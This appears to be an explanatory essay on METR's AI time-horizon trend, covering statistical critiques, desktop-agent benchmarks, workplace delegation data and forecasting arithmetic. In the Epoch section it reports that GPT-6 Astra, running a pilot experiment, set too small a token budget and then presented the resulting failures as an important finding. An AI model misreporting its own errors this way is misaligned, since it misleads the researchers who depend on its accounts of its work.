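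Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much tasks that take humans the same time differ in difficulty for AI. Moss modelled each task's difficulty as a function of its human time plus a random amount specific to that task. By this estimate, a sizeable share of the tasks are as hard for AI as a typical task that takes humans 22 times as long.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length cancel out at the 50% horizon, because harder tasks lower the average success rate as much as easier ones raise it. At the 80% horizon, harder tasks lower it more. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. Its chance can be at most 20 percentage points higher on an unusually easy task, but 60 or more points lower on an unusually hard one. Its success rate over all tasks of that length will therefore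 be below 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random. METR's figure was about 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten.

Readers of the post disputed this. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss had described METR's horizon as the horizon for tasks of average difficulty, but conceded that this was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that also averaged over easy and hard tasks. Its 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's.

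The statistician suspected that the disagreement came from tasks whose human time is an expert's estimate. If an expert estimates two hours for a task that takes ten, the task will look unusually hard for its length, and the expert's error will appear as a real difference in difficulty in a statistical model that uses the estimate as the true time. Such errors may be common. The statistician recalled hearing that, among some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

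In the discussion, Moss described knowledge about 80% horizons as "very prior-driven", meaning that the answers depend largely on what the statistician assumes beforehand. That seems right. METR's 80% horizons could be too long or too short, and more measurements of how long humans take would do more to settle which than another model of the existing data. The published 80% figures are therefore only a rough guide for an employer deciding which tasks to hand over unsupervised.

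### Which growth curves the data can distinguish

Moss's title refers to a different result, about the shape of the trend. Moss fitted four curves of ability over time to the TH1.1 data: a straight line, which means steady exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, in which growth speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve, which levels off. All four fit the past data about equally well.

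| Growth curve | Average date for a one-month 50% horizon | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never reached | not given |

The gap between the curves widens for more distant milestones. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work in July 2032, and the quadratic reaches it in December 2029. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact.

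One reader objected that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, which the more sharply bent curves would probably fit badly. Moss then repeated the analysis with the TH1 and TH1.1 data combined. The four curves still fit about equally well, although adding the older models produced a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fits easily. Earlier data doesn't help much if the pace of progress has changed, since one has to decide how much of it is still relevant.

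Moss's straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1 months), which agrees well with METR's. But a single doubling time only makes sense if growth is exponential, and under the other curves it changes from year to year. METR's November estimate is too uncertain to decide between the curves.

Given what Nguyen and Fithian found, even a clear acceleration in the horizon would be ambiguous. Where difficulty rises slowly with human time, steady gains in ability make the horizon grow faster. A forecaster who saw the horizon double in two months instead of four would need to know whether agents were improving faster or had reached a range of task lengths where difficulty rises more slowly.

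### Why agents fail at long tasks

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a very simple explanation of why success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord suggested that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute that a task would take a human. The chance of success then shrinks in the same way as a lump of radioactive material, by half over each equal stretch of time. If $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task with human time $t$ is:

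$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 25% on a four-hour task and 12.5% on a six-hour task. One would expect this pattern if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. The model uses only one number per agent, from which one can calculate the horizon at every other level of reliability. The 80% horizon, for instance, is always about 32% of the 50% horizon.

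Ord's constant-risk model and METR's curve agree at the 50% horizon but differ greatly on long tasks. For GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, METR's curve gives a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task and 9% on a 40-hour task. Ord's model gives 9% and about one in 190,000. Under Ord's model, 80% horizons would be about a third of 50% horizons, but METR's are only a quarter to a sixth, which again suggests that success declines more gradually than the model predicts.

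Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. By then Fergus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

The number $s$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. If $\kappa$ is 1, the risk is constant and the formula is equivalent to Ord's. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the risk falls. Hamilton found values of $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task proceeds.

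Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the success curve can't support this conclusion. The curve compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow an agent through one task, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline in success.

Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. On every task the risk is constant, as in Ord's original model, but the half-life is eight hours for easy tasks and one hour for hard ones. The probabilities of success are then:

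| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

The risk is constant on each task, at about 8% an hour on the easy ones and 50% an hour on the hard ones. The last column averages over both, so on its own it makes the risk appear to fall steeply. Success drops by 29% over the first hour and by 23% over the second, but by only about 10% an hour between the fourth hour and the eighth, because nearly all the successes at eight hours are on easy tasks.

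Zhao proves that this is possible for any METR-style curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The ratios that Kwa and colleagues reported meet this condition. Such a curve is also compatible with a risk that rises within each task. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't distinguish the three explanations, because they can all produce exactly the same curve.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show how the risk of failure changes within it. In the example, the probability that two attempts at a two-hour task both succeed is 38% (the average of 84% squared and 25% squared), the same as the success rate of a single attempt at a four-hour task. If the risk is constant within each task, requiring two successes lowers the average success rate as much as doubling the task's length. Requiring two successes has a smaller effect than doubling the length if the risk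 rises during a task, and a larger effect if the risk falls.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual attempts. Among the models that passed the data checks, none had a 95% interval entirely above one doubling, so the data give no evidence that risk declines within a task. For the five strongest models in TH1, the intervals were entirely below one doubling, which suggests that risk rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. The intervals stayed below one doubling when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, so that a technical problem in one batch couldn't make the attempts agree.

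The results for TH1.1 are less consistent. In Zhao's main analysis, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below one doubling, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

A result below one doubling might also mean that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than its human time, without the risk changing as the agent works. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give agents the same task in several lengths, for example by ending it at different points, and METR's suites don't do this.

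If agents fail at long tasks because small risks add up, users could split a long job into short pieces and check each before going on. If agents fail because some jobs contain a part they can't do, splitting the job would only show which part that is, and running the agent again would rarely help. The high share of unanimous results suggests that jobs with such a part are common, at least among METR's tasks.

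### Beyond software

On METR's software tasks, human time predicts an agent's success well overall. In July 2025, the METR researchers Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to benchmarks from other domains. Horizons were much shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for mathematics or programming, although they had generally been growing in all three. For questions about videos, Nguyen and Fithian report that the METR study found only a low correlation between human time and AI success. Kwa and Cheng doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. A plausible reason is that people spend most of their time watching the video, and that time has little to do with how hard the question is. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similarly weak relation for a broad range of paid work.

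Some readers took the similar trends in other domains as confirmation of METR's original result. A critic who had written an article about METR's graph, replying to readers on Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that the benchmarks share too many faults to count as independent evidence. Many of their human times are guesses by the people who annotated the tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. If that training raised scores everywhere at once, the similar trends would be evidence that companies pursue benchmarks in similar ways, but much weaker evidence about AI's ability in each domain. The trends may still be correct, but their agreement gives less support to METR's result.

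XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests this more directly, with 108 tasks in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs and websites. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts in an email inbox against bank charges, finding personal details in an earlier report, and reacting to a message that arrives while it is working. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

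The benchmark's developers report that 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for humans are hard for agents. A task counts as easy for humans if it takes them under 30 minutes, and as hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available points on average, with partial credit for intermediate results. The 44.4% is therefore a share of tasks, not a failure rate. On another 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for humans, the models earned 30% to 70% of the points, and only 11.1% were easy for agents too.

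These percentages probably come from few tasks. If the comparison covers all 108 tasks, the published percentages fit only one split: nine tasks under 30 minutes, 61 between 30 minutes and two hours, and 38 above two hours. The 44.4% would then be four of the nine tasks under 30 minutes.

The completion rate is more informative than the 44.4% figure, and it is lower. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes. Agents can earn many points without completing a task, for instance by filling in most of an expense claim correctly but submitting it with one wrong field.

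Human time still predicted difficulty for agents to some extent. The share of tasks that were hard for agents rose from 44.4% in the shortest group to 57.4% in the middle group and 76.3% in the longest, and no model in the comparison completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes. The results differ from METR's mainly on short tasks. On METR's suite, even early-2025 models almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes, and success fell as tasks got longer. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, success is well below 50% even on the shortest tasks and falls further from there. Success rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 therefore never cross 50% in these results, and a 50% horizon would have to be extrapolated to tasks shorter than nearly all of those tested. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

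Some of what makes a task hard for an AI agent takes a person almost no time to handle. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person follows it with the mouse and closes it. The agent receives a still picture, works out where the close button is, and clicks there after the button has moved. Adding the moving advertisement hardly changes how long the task takes a person, but it can greatly reduce the agent's chance of success.

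The contrast with METR's tasks partly reflects how the developers chose their own. They looked for workflows with features that agents handle badly, such as hidden information and instructions that change midway, and a benchmark built that way will show low scores at every length. Most of the short tasks could be unusually hard for agents. Selection and length together make a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised edition of the older version of the benchmark, whose tasks take people a median of about two minutes, against 20.6% at best on the new one. The tests also date from about June 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Better scores would lengthen any horizon calculated from these tasks, but the moving advertisement would still add almost nothing to the time people need for them.

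## How test results compare with success in real workplaces

The drifting advertisement in *OSWORLD 2.0* is an example of what METR calls messiness, meaning features of real work that test tasks mostly lack. A messy task might have an unclear goal, leave out information the worker has to find, or produce a result that no program can score. If agents do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, a horizon measured on METR's suite will overstate how much work an employer could hand over to agents.

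### How METR scored messiness

Kwa and colleagues gave each of their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks one point for every feature it had from a list of 16 that they expected to make real work harder for agents. These features include possible irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

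To separate messiness from length, METR compared the success rate on each task with the rate predicted from human completion time alone. Success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. If that trend continued beyond the tested range, a task with a messiness score of 9 would have a success rate almost 50 percentage points below that of an average METR task of the same length. The trend can't stay linear for long, since success rates can't fall below zero, and giving all 16 features equal weight is crude. Still, the estimate suggests that messiness matters a lot for the kind of work that METR's first suite left out.

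Messiness had much less effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group and found that agents had improved at similar rates on both. This is some reason to trust the doubling time more than the horizon itself, although it is little evidence about tasks messier than any in the suite.

### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Part of the gap between test results and workplace success comes from how the tests are scored. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks parts of it. The evidence comes from *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), in which METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers, the people responsible for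 the code. METR's staff then reviewed a sample of the attempts by hand, as a maintainer would, and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. The agent had often solved the central problem but had written too few tests, left out documentation or produced code that was hard to maintain.

METR estimated that someone would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the roughly 1.3 hours the original developers had taken per task. The agent's work could therefore still be useful, but a passing score doesn't account for the repair time. The study covered only 18 tasks and one model from early 2025, so it can't provide a general conversion rate between the two kinds of grading.

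In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one into the project's official code. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary even for good work. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so an agent whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

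Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than under automatic grading. Their scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, though METR considers this result much less certain. The agents had only one try, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and can revise, so the study measures how often a first draft is good enough. An agent that could respond to a review would presumably do better.

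### Success on work that researchers delegate

METR chose the tasks in both studies. AI companies can also study how their own staff use agents in their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish tasks delegated by the company's researchers without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

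These rates make it possible to calculate a rough workplace horizon. The middle of the shorter range on a logarithmic scale is 2.8 hours, and the middle of the longer range is 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's success curve through those two points gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
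| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months and just outside that estimate's interval. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. METR noticed the same oddity in its own curves. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it.

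The human times in these data are less certain than METR's. When researchers delegate a task, nobody normally finds out how long it would have taken them, so a two-to-four-hour task is one that a person or a system judged would take that long.

A more serious difficulty is that the tasks changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. Success varies greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If researchers at first delegated equal numbers of both, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then learned from experience and made 70% of the tasks training-run checks, the rate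 would rise to 63% without any change in the agents.

The bias could also go the other way. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Agents' running time at OpenAI had grown elevenfold by October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so researchers were probably delegating much work that they would have done themselves in March. The success rates alone don't show which effect was larger, but OpenAI could separate the two by saving a sample of the March tasks, with their original files and instructions, and giving them to the October agents.

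They also leave out tasks that researchers didn't delegate. If researchers mostly keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, the success rate on all two-to-four-hour research tasks would be lower than 46%.

### Naam's comparison with the test horizons

Three days after OpenAI published its data, the technology writer Ramez Naam used it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that METR's trend and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam compared workplace horizons at 80% success with test horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's workplace horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam based the Google figure on data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document Google published to describe the model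 and its test results.

Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September 2026 had a test horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems reasonable. If Naam used the same workplace horizons for the smaller ratios, the test horizons in that comparison were between six and seven hours.

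The conversion from ECI to a horizon is needed because METR doesn't measure every model, and because its older suite gives no reliable figures above 16 hours. It starts from models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the score gives a roughly straight line:

$$\log_2 h = a + bE$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, $E$ is the ECI score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from those models. The formula then converts the ECI score of a model that METR hasn't measured into an estimated horizon. Because the formula uses a logarithm, adding a fixed number of points to the score multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor.

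Published scores give a rough idea of that factor. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had a score of 166, just behind the leaders (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have doubled about three times in those eleven months, or about once for every four points.

### Whether the objections explain the gap

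Naam considers three objections to this comparison: that the ECI may be a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some workplace tasks may be impossible.

The ECI is imperfect for this purpose because it mixes mathematics with programming, and models can be much better at one than the other. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a score of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Using software scores instead of overall ones would shorten Astra's inferred horizon by about 30% and lengthen that of Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 164 overall and 167 for software. Neither correction comes near a factor of 33, which corresponds to about five doublings, or about 20 ECI points, more than the whole difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra.

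The relation between ECI scores and METR's time horizons may also have changed over time. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If one straight line had related the two measures throughout, they should have sped up at the same time and by the same proportion. A line fitted mostly to older models would therefore tend to overestimate the horizons of newer ones.

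This probably inflates the 26.7-hour estimate. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about five hours by September 2026. Reaching 26.7 hours by then would require a doubling roughly every two months, which is at the fast end of METR's interval. The ratios of 133 and 177 could therefore be about five times too large. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more reliable, because they imply a horizon of six or seven hours, close to what METR's trend predicts. Naam's main point therefore survives the first objection, though the two largest ratios are probably too high.

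The second objection is harder to settle. Naam used almost no data from Anthropic because the company has published less about its internal work than OpenAI has. Public models give little sign that Anthropic has a large lead. Fable 5.1 was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on the ECI, which is half a doubling by the estimate above. Anthropic's staff may have better models than the public ones, or better ways of using them. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That measure weights tasks by human time, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and Claude can lead a task while a person supervises it, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of unassisted success.

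METR, an outside evaluator, has seen some of the missing evidence. According to The Rundown AI, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the recent rate of improvement in Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants all the companies to publish as much as OpenAI does. That would help answer the objection, but until it happens, a large internal lead remains possible. Such a lead still wouldn't vindicate the test horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models.

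The objection about impossible tasks matters more than it might seem. In a workplace, some delegated tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. The agent may lack permission to open a file, or a researcher may ask it to make an idea work that can't work. METR removes broken tasks from its suites, while a record of real work includes them. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible at every length, the success rate an employer sees is:

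$$S(t) = (1-q)\,p(t)$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's success rate on the tasks that can be done. If $q$ is 10%, the agent needs to succeed on 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, that shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3. At 15% the factor is 5.5. At 20% there is no 80% horizon at all, however good the agent is. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, which makes 80% an awkward level at which to compare a test with a workplace.

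Impossible tasks would have to be fairly common, though not implausibly so, to explain a factor of 33 by themselves. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the two horizons are measured in different people's hours. OpenAI's figures concern tasks that would take its researchers two to four hours, and those researchers presumably know their own projects. METR's baseliners lack that familiarity, and in METR's small comparison such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same were true at OpenAI, the factor of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7, and impossible tasks could account for much of what remained.

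At 50% success, the same correction would turn OpenAI's implied workplace horizon of 2.2 hours into 11 to 40 hours for someone new to the project. The upper end matches the working week that METR's newer tests suggest for GPT-6 Astra. The workplace data and METR's measurements may therefore be compatible, but the range is too wide, and the experiment behind it too small, to confirm this.

Naam still has a practical point. Someone who sees a horizon of several hours at 80% reliability might reasonably expect to hand an agent half a day's work, but at OpenAI they would usually be disappointed. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models less successful on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and more verifiable. But this evidence doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong, because the chart describes different tasks and different people.

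Naam's argument about growth avoids some of these problems, because both horizons should double at the same speed if workplace hours and METR's hours differ by a constant factor. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The table above also shows much slower growth from March to October, but only at 80%. At 50%, the workplace horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, compared with 3.9 at METR's doubling time. If the tasks were comparable, this difference is real, but it is modest compared with a ratio of 33 or 133. A forecaster would need the fixed sample of old tasks to know whether the difference reflects slower progress or harder assignments.

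### Work that needs judgment

If results on tests and in workplaces differed by a constant factor, it would be fairly easy to adjust for. It would be more troubling if agents were improving quickly at work that a program can check and slowly at everything else. This is plausible because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an attempt at once. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration in its index roughly coincided with leading developers' growing focus on this kind of training.

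Kinniment and colleagues looked for this difference in METR's capability update of November 2026. They extended the time horizon graph and also gave models tasks that require the kind of judgment used in AI research. In one task, models proposed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the proposals. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

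Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's bar was lower than what its staff would want to use. Verbal ratings also can't show whether this improvement was fast or slow compared with growth in the time horizon. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The difficulty seems inherent to such tasks, because the score for a proposed evaluation depends on who reads it, and a better reader may find faults that an earlier one missed.

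OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints in interviews for the company's report, criticising agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" they produced. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These opinions come from inside one company, but they suggest that agents' judgment is improving too, even if nobody has a good way to measure it.

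### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

Two further tests use work that somebody needed and have people grade the results. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

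When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Poor quality was the most common fault, affecting 45.6% of the failures, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

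The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is good evidence that agents are improving even at work that can't be scored automatically. But freelance projects are less messy than most jobs. The client has to put everything the freelancer needs into a brief and some files, so the freelancer starts with as little background as one of METR's baseliners. If messiness and missing context are separate obstacles, the index includes a good deal of messiness but not much missing context. The projects also take humans long enough that a score of 41% would suggest a 50% time horizon of several hours, provided that length predicts success across such varied work. That is doubtful, since an agent may find a short animation harder than a long spreadsheet.

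Epoch AI tested agents on work that depends more on knowing the organisation. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards Epoch would apply to an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

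That score is not a success rate. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. Agents met the easier requirements more often than the harder ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic test could easily have passed the experiment's code, because the program ran and produced results, and Astra's mistake was in how it interpreted them.

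Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead the ECI. Converting those two models' ECI scores to time horizons gives horizons of many hours. Yet Fable 5.2 matched or beat a freelancer on two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The difference suggests that agents' success depends heavily on how much of the necessary knowledge fits into a brief.

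Epoch's test is also biased, because it leaves out a task that agents can already do. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, only tasks that agents still fail will remain, and the average could stay near 65% for years even as Epoch hands over more and more of its work.

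## How forecasters turn the trend into dates

A forecaster needs three numbers to get a date out of METR's trend: the horizon of the best current agents, the doubling time, and the horizon at which agents could do whatever the forecast is about, such as AI research. If $D$ is the doubling time, the wait is:

$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{start}}}$$

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the starting horizon and the target. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At the original doubling time of seven months, agents would reach it about 24 months later, in May 2028. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR estimated in November 2026, they would need about 12 months. In early 2025, when the best horizon was still under an hour, extrapolating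 the long-run trend to a working month gave a date of about 2030.

The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's interval for Mythos Preview (8.5 and 55 hours) and for a target of one working year (2,000 hours).

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Wait at 7 months | Wait at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | Working month | 4.3 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 16 hours | Working month | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
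| 55 hours | Working month | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 8.5 hours | Working year | 7.9 | 55 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours | Working year | 7.0 | 49 months | 25 months |
| 55 hours | Working year | 5.2 | 36 months | 19 months |

The formula uses only the ratio of the target to the starting horizon, so doubling or halving either one moves the date by one doubling time. The uncertainty about Mythos Preview's horizon amounts to 10 months at the fast doubling time and 19 at the slow one. Changing the target from a working month to a working year adds 13 months at the fast doubling time and 25 at the slow one. An error in the doubling time scales the whole wait, so it matters more for distant targets. Using seven months instead of 3.6 delays the date for a working month by one year and the date for a working year by two.

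The target is usually the weakest input. The starting horizon and the doubling time come from tests, but forecasters have to guess the target, and their guesses differ by much more than a factor of twelve. The doubling time is also fairly robust to errors in METR's human times. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed it by less than 10%, which would move a date 12 months away by about a month, whereas changing the starting horizon by a factor of 2.3 would move the date by more than four months.

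This robustness is limited to the kind of task METR tests. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, someone forecasting other kinds of work has little reason to assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

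### Allowances for real work

The formula gives the date when agents will have a 50% chance of completing tasks like METR's. A forecaster who wants a date for useful work has to adjust for other requirements, mostly by multiplying the target horizon, which adds doublings. The 80% horizon of the models in METR's original paper was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% reliability adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or seven to nine months at the fast doubling time. If the work requires an established employee's background knowledge, METR's small comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests a factor of 5 to 18, which adds another 8 to 15 months. The forecaster also has to allow for messiness, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

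These allowances overlap. Naam found a factor of 33 between test horizons and OpenAI's workplace horizon at 80% success. Allowing for it would add about 18 months, but the factor presumably includes both messiness and missing context. It also may not stay at 33, because Naam found that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would give. If that continues, no fixed allowance will be large enough. Deployment is simpler to allow for, because forecasters can directly add the months a company takes to release a model and reorganise work around it.

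In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an extrapolation without such allowances that puts 200-hour tasks in July 2027. If the best agents had a horizon of about 40 hours at publication, 200 hours was 2.3 doublings away, or a little over eight months. Doubling times of 2.1 and 4.9 months, the ends of METR's interval, would move the date to April or November 2027. The forecast depends on the trend continuing and applies only to tasks like those in METR's suites. It could also be impossible to check, because METR may not have enough tasks of that length.

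### How forecasts of the horizon turned out

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt published a forecast in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Horizons had doubled every 135 days so far that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt thought the faster pace might reflect a single jump with o3, followed by a return to the older pace, and expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years or so. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach two working weeks around the start of 2028.

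With a doubling time of 170 days, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 137 minutes to between 15 and 16 hours by November 2026, or to 24 hours starting from GPT-5's TH1.1 figure of 214 minutes. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly complete tasks of about a working week, so the forecast was too low by roughly one doubling. If METR's current doubling time holds, horizons will reach two weeks in the spring of 2027, most of a year earlier than forecast.

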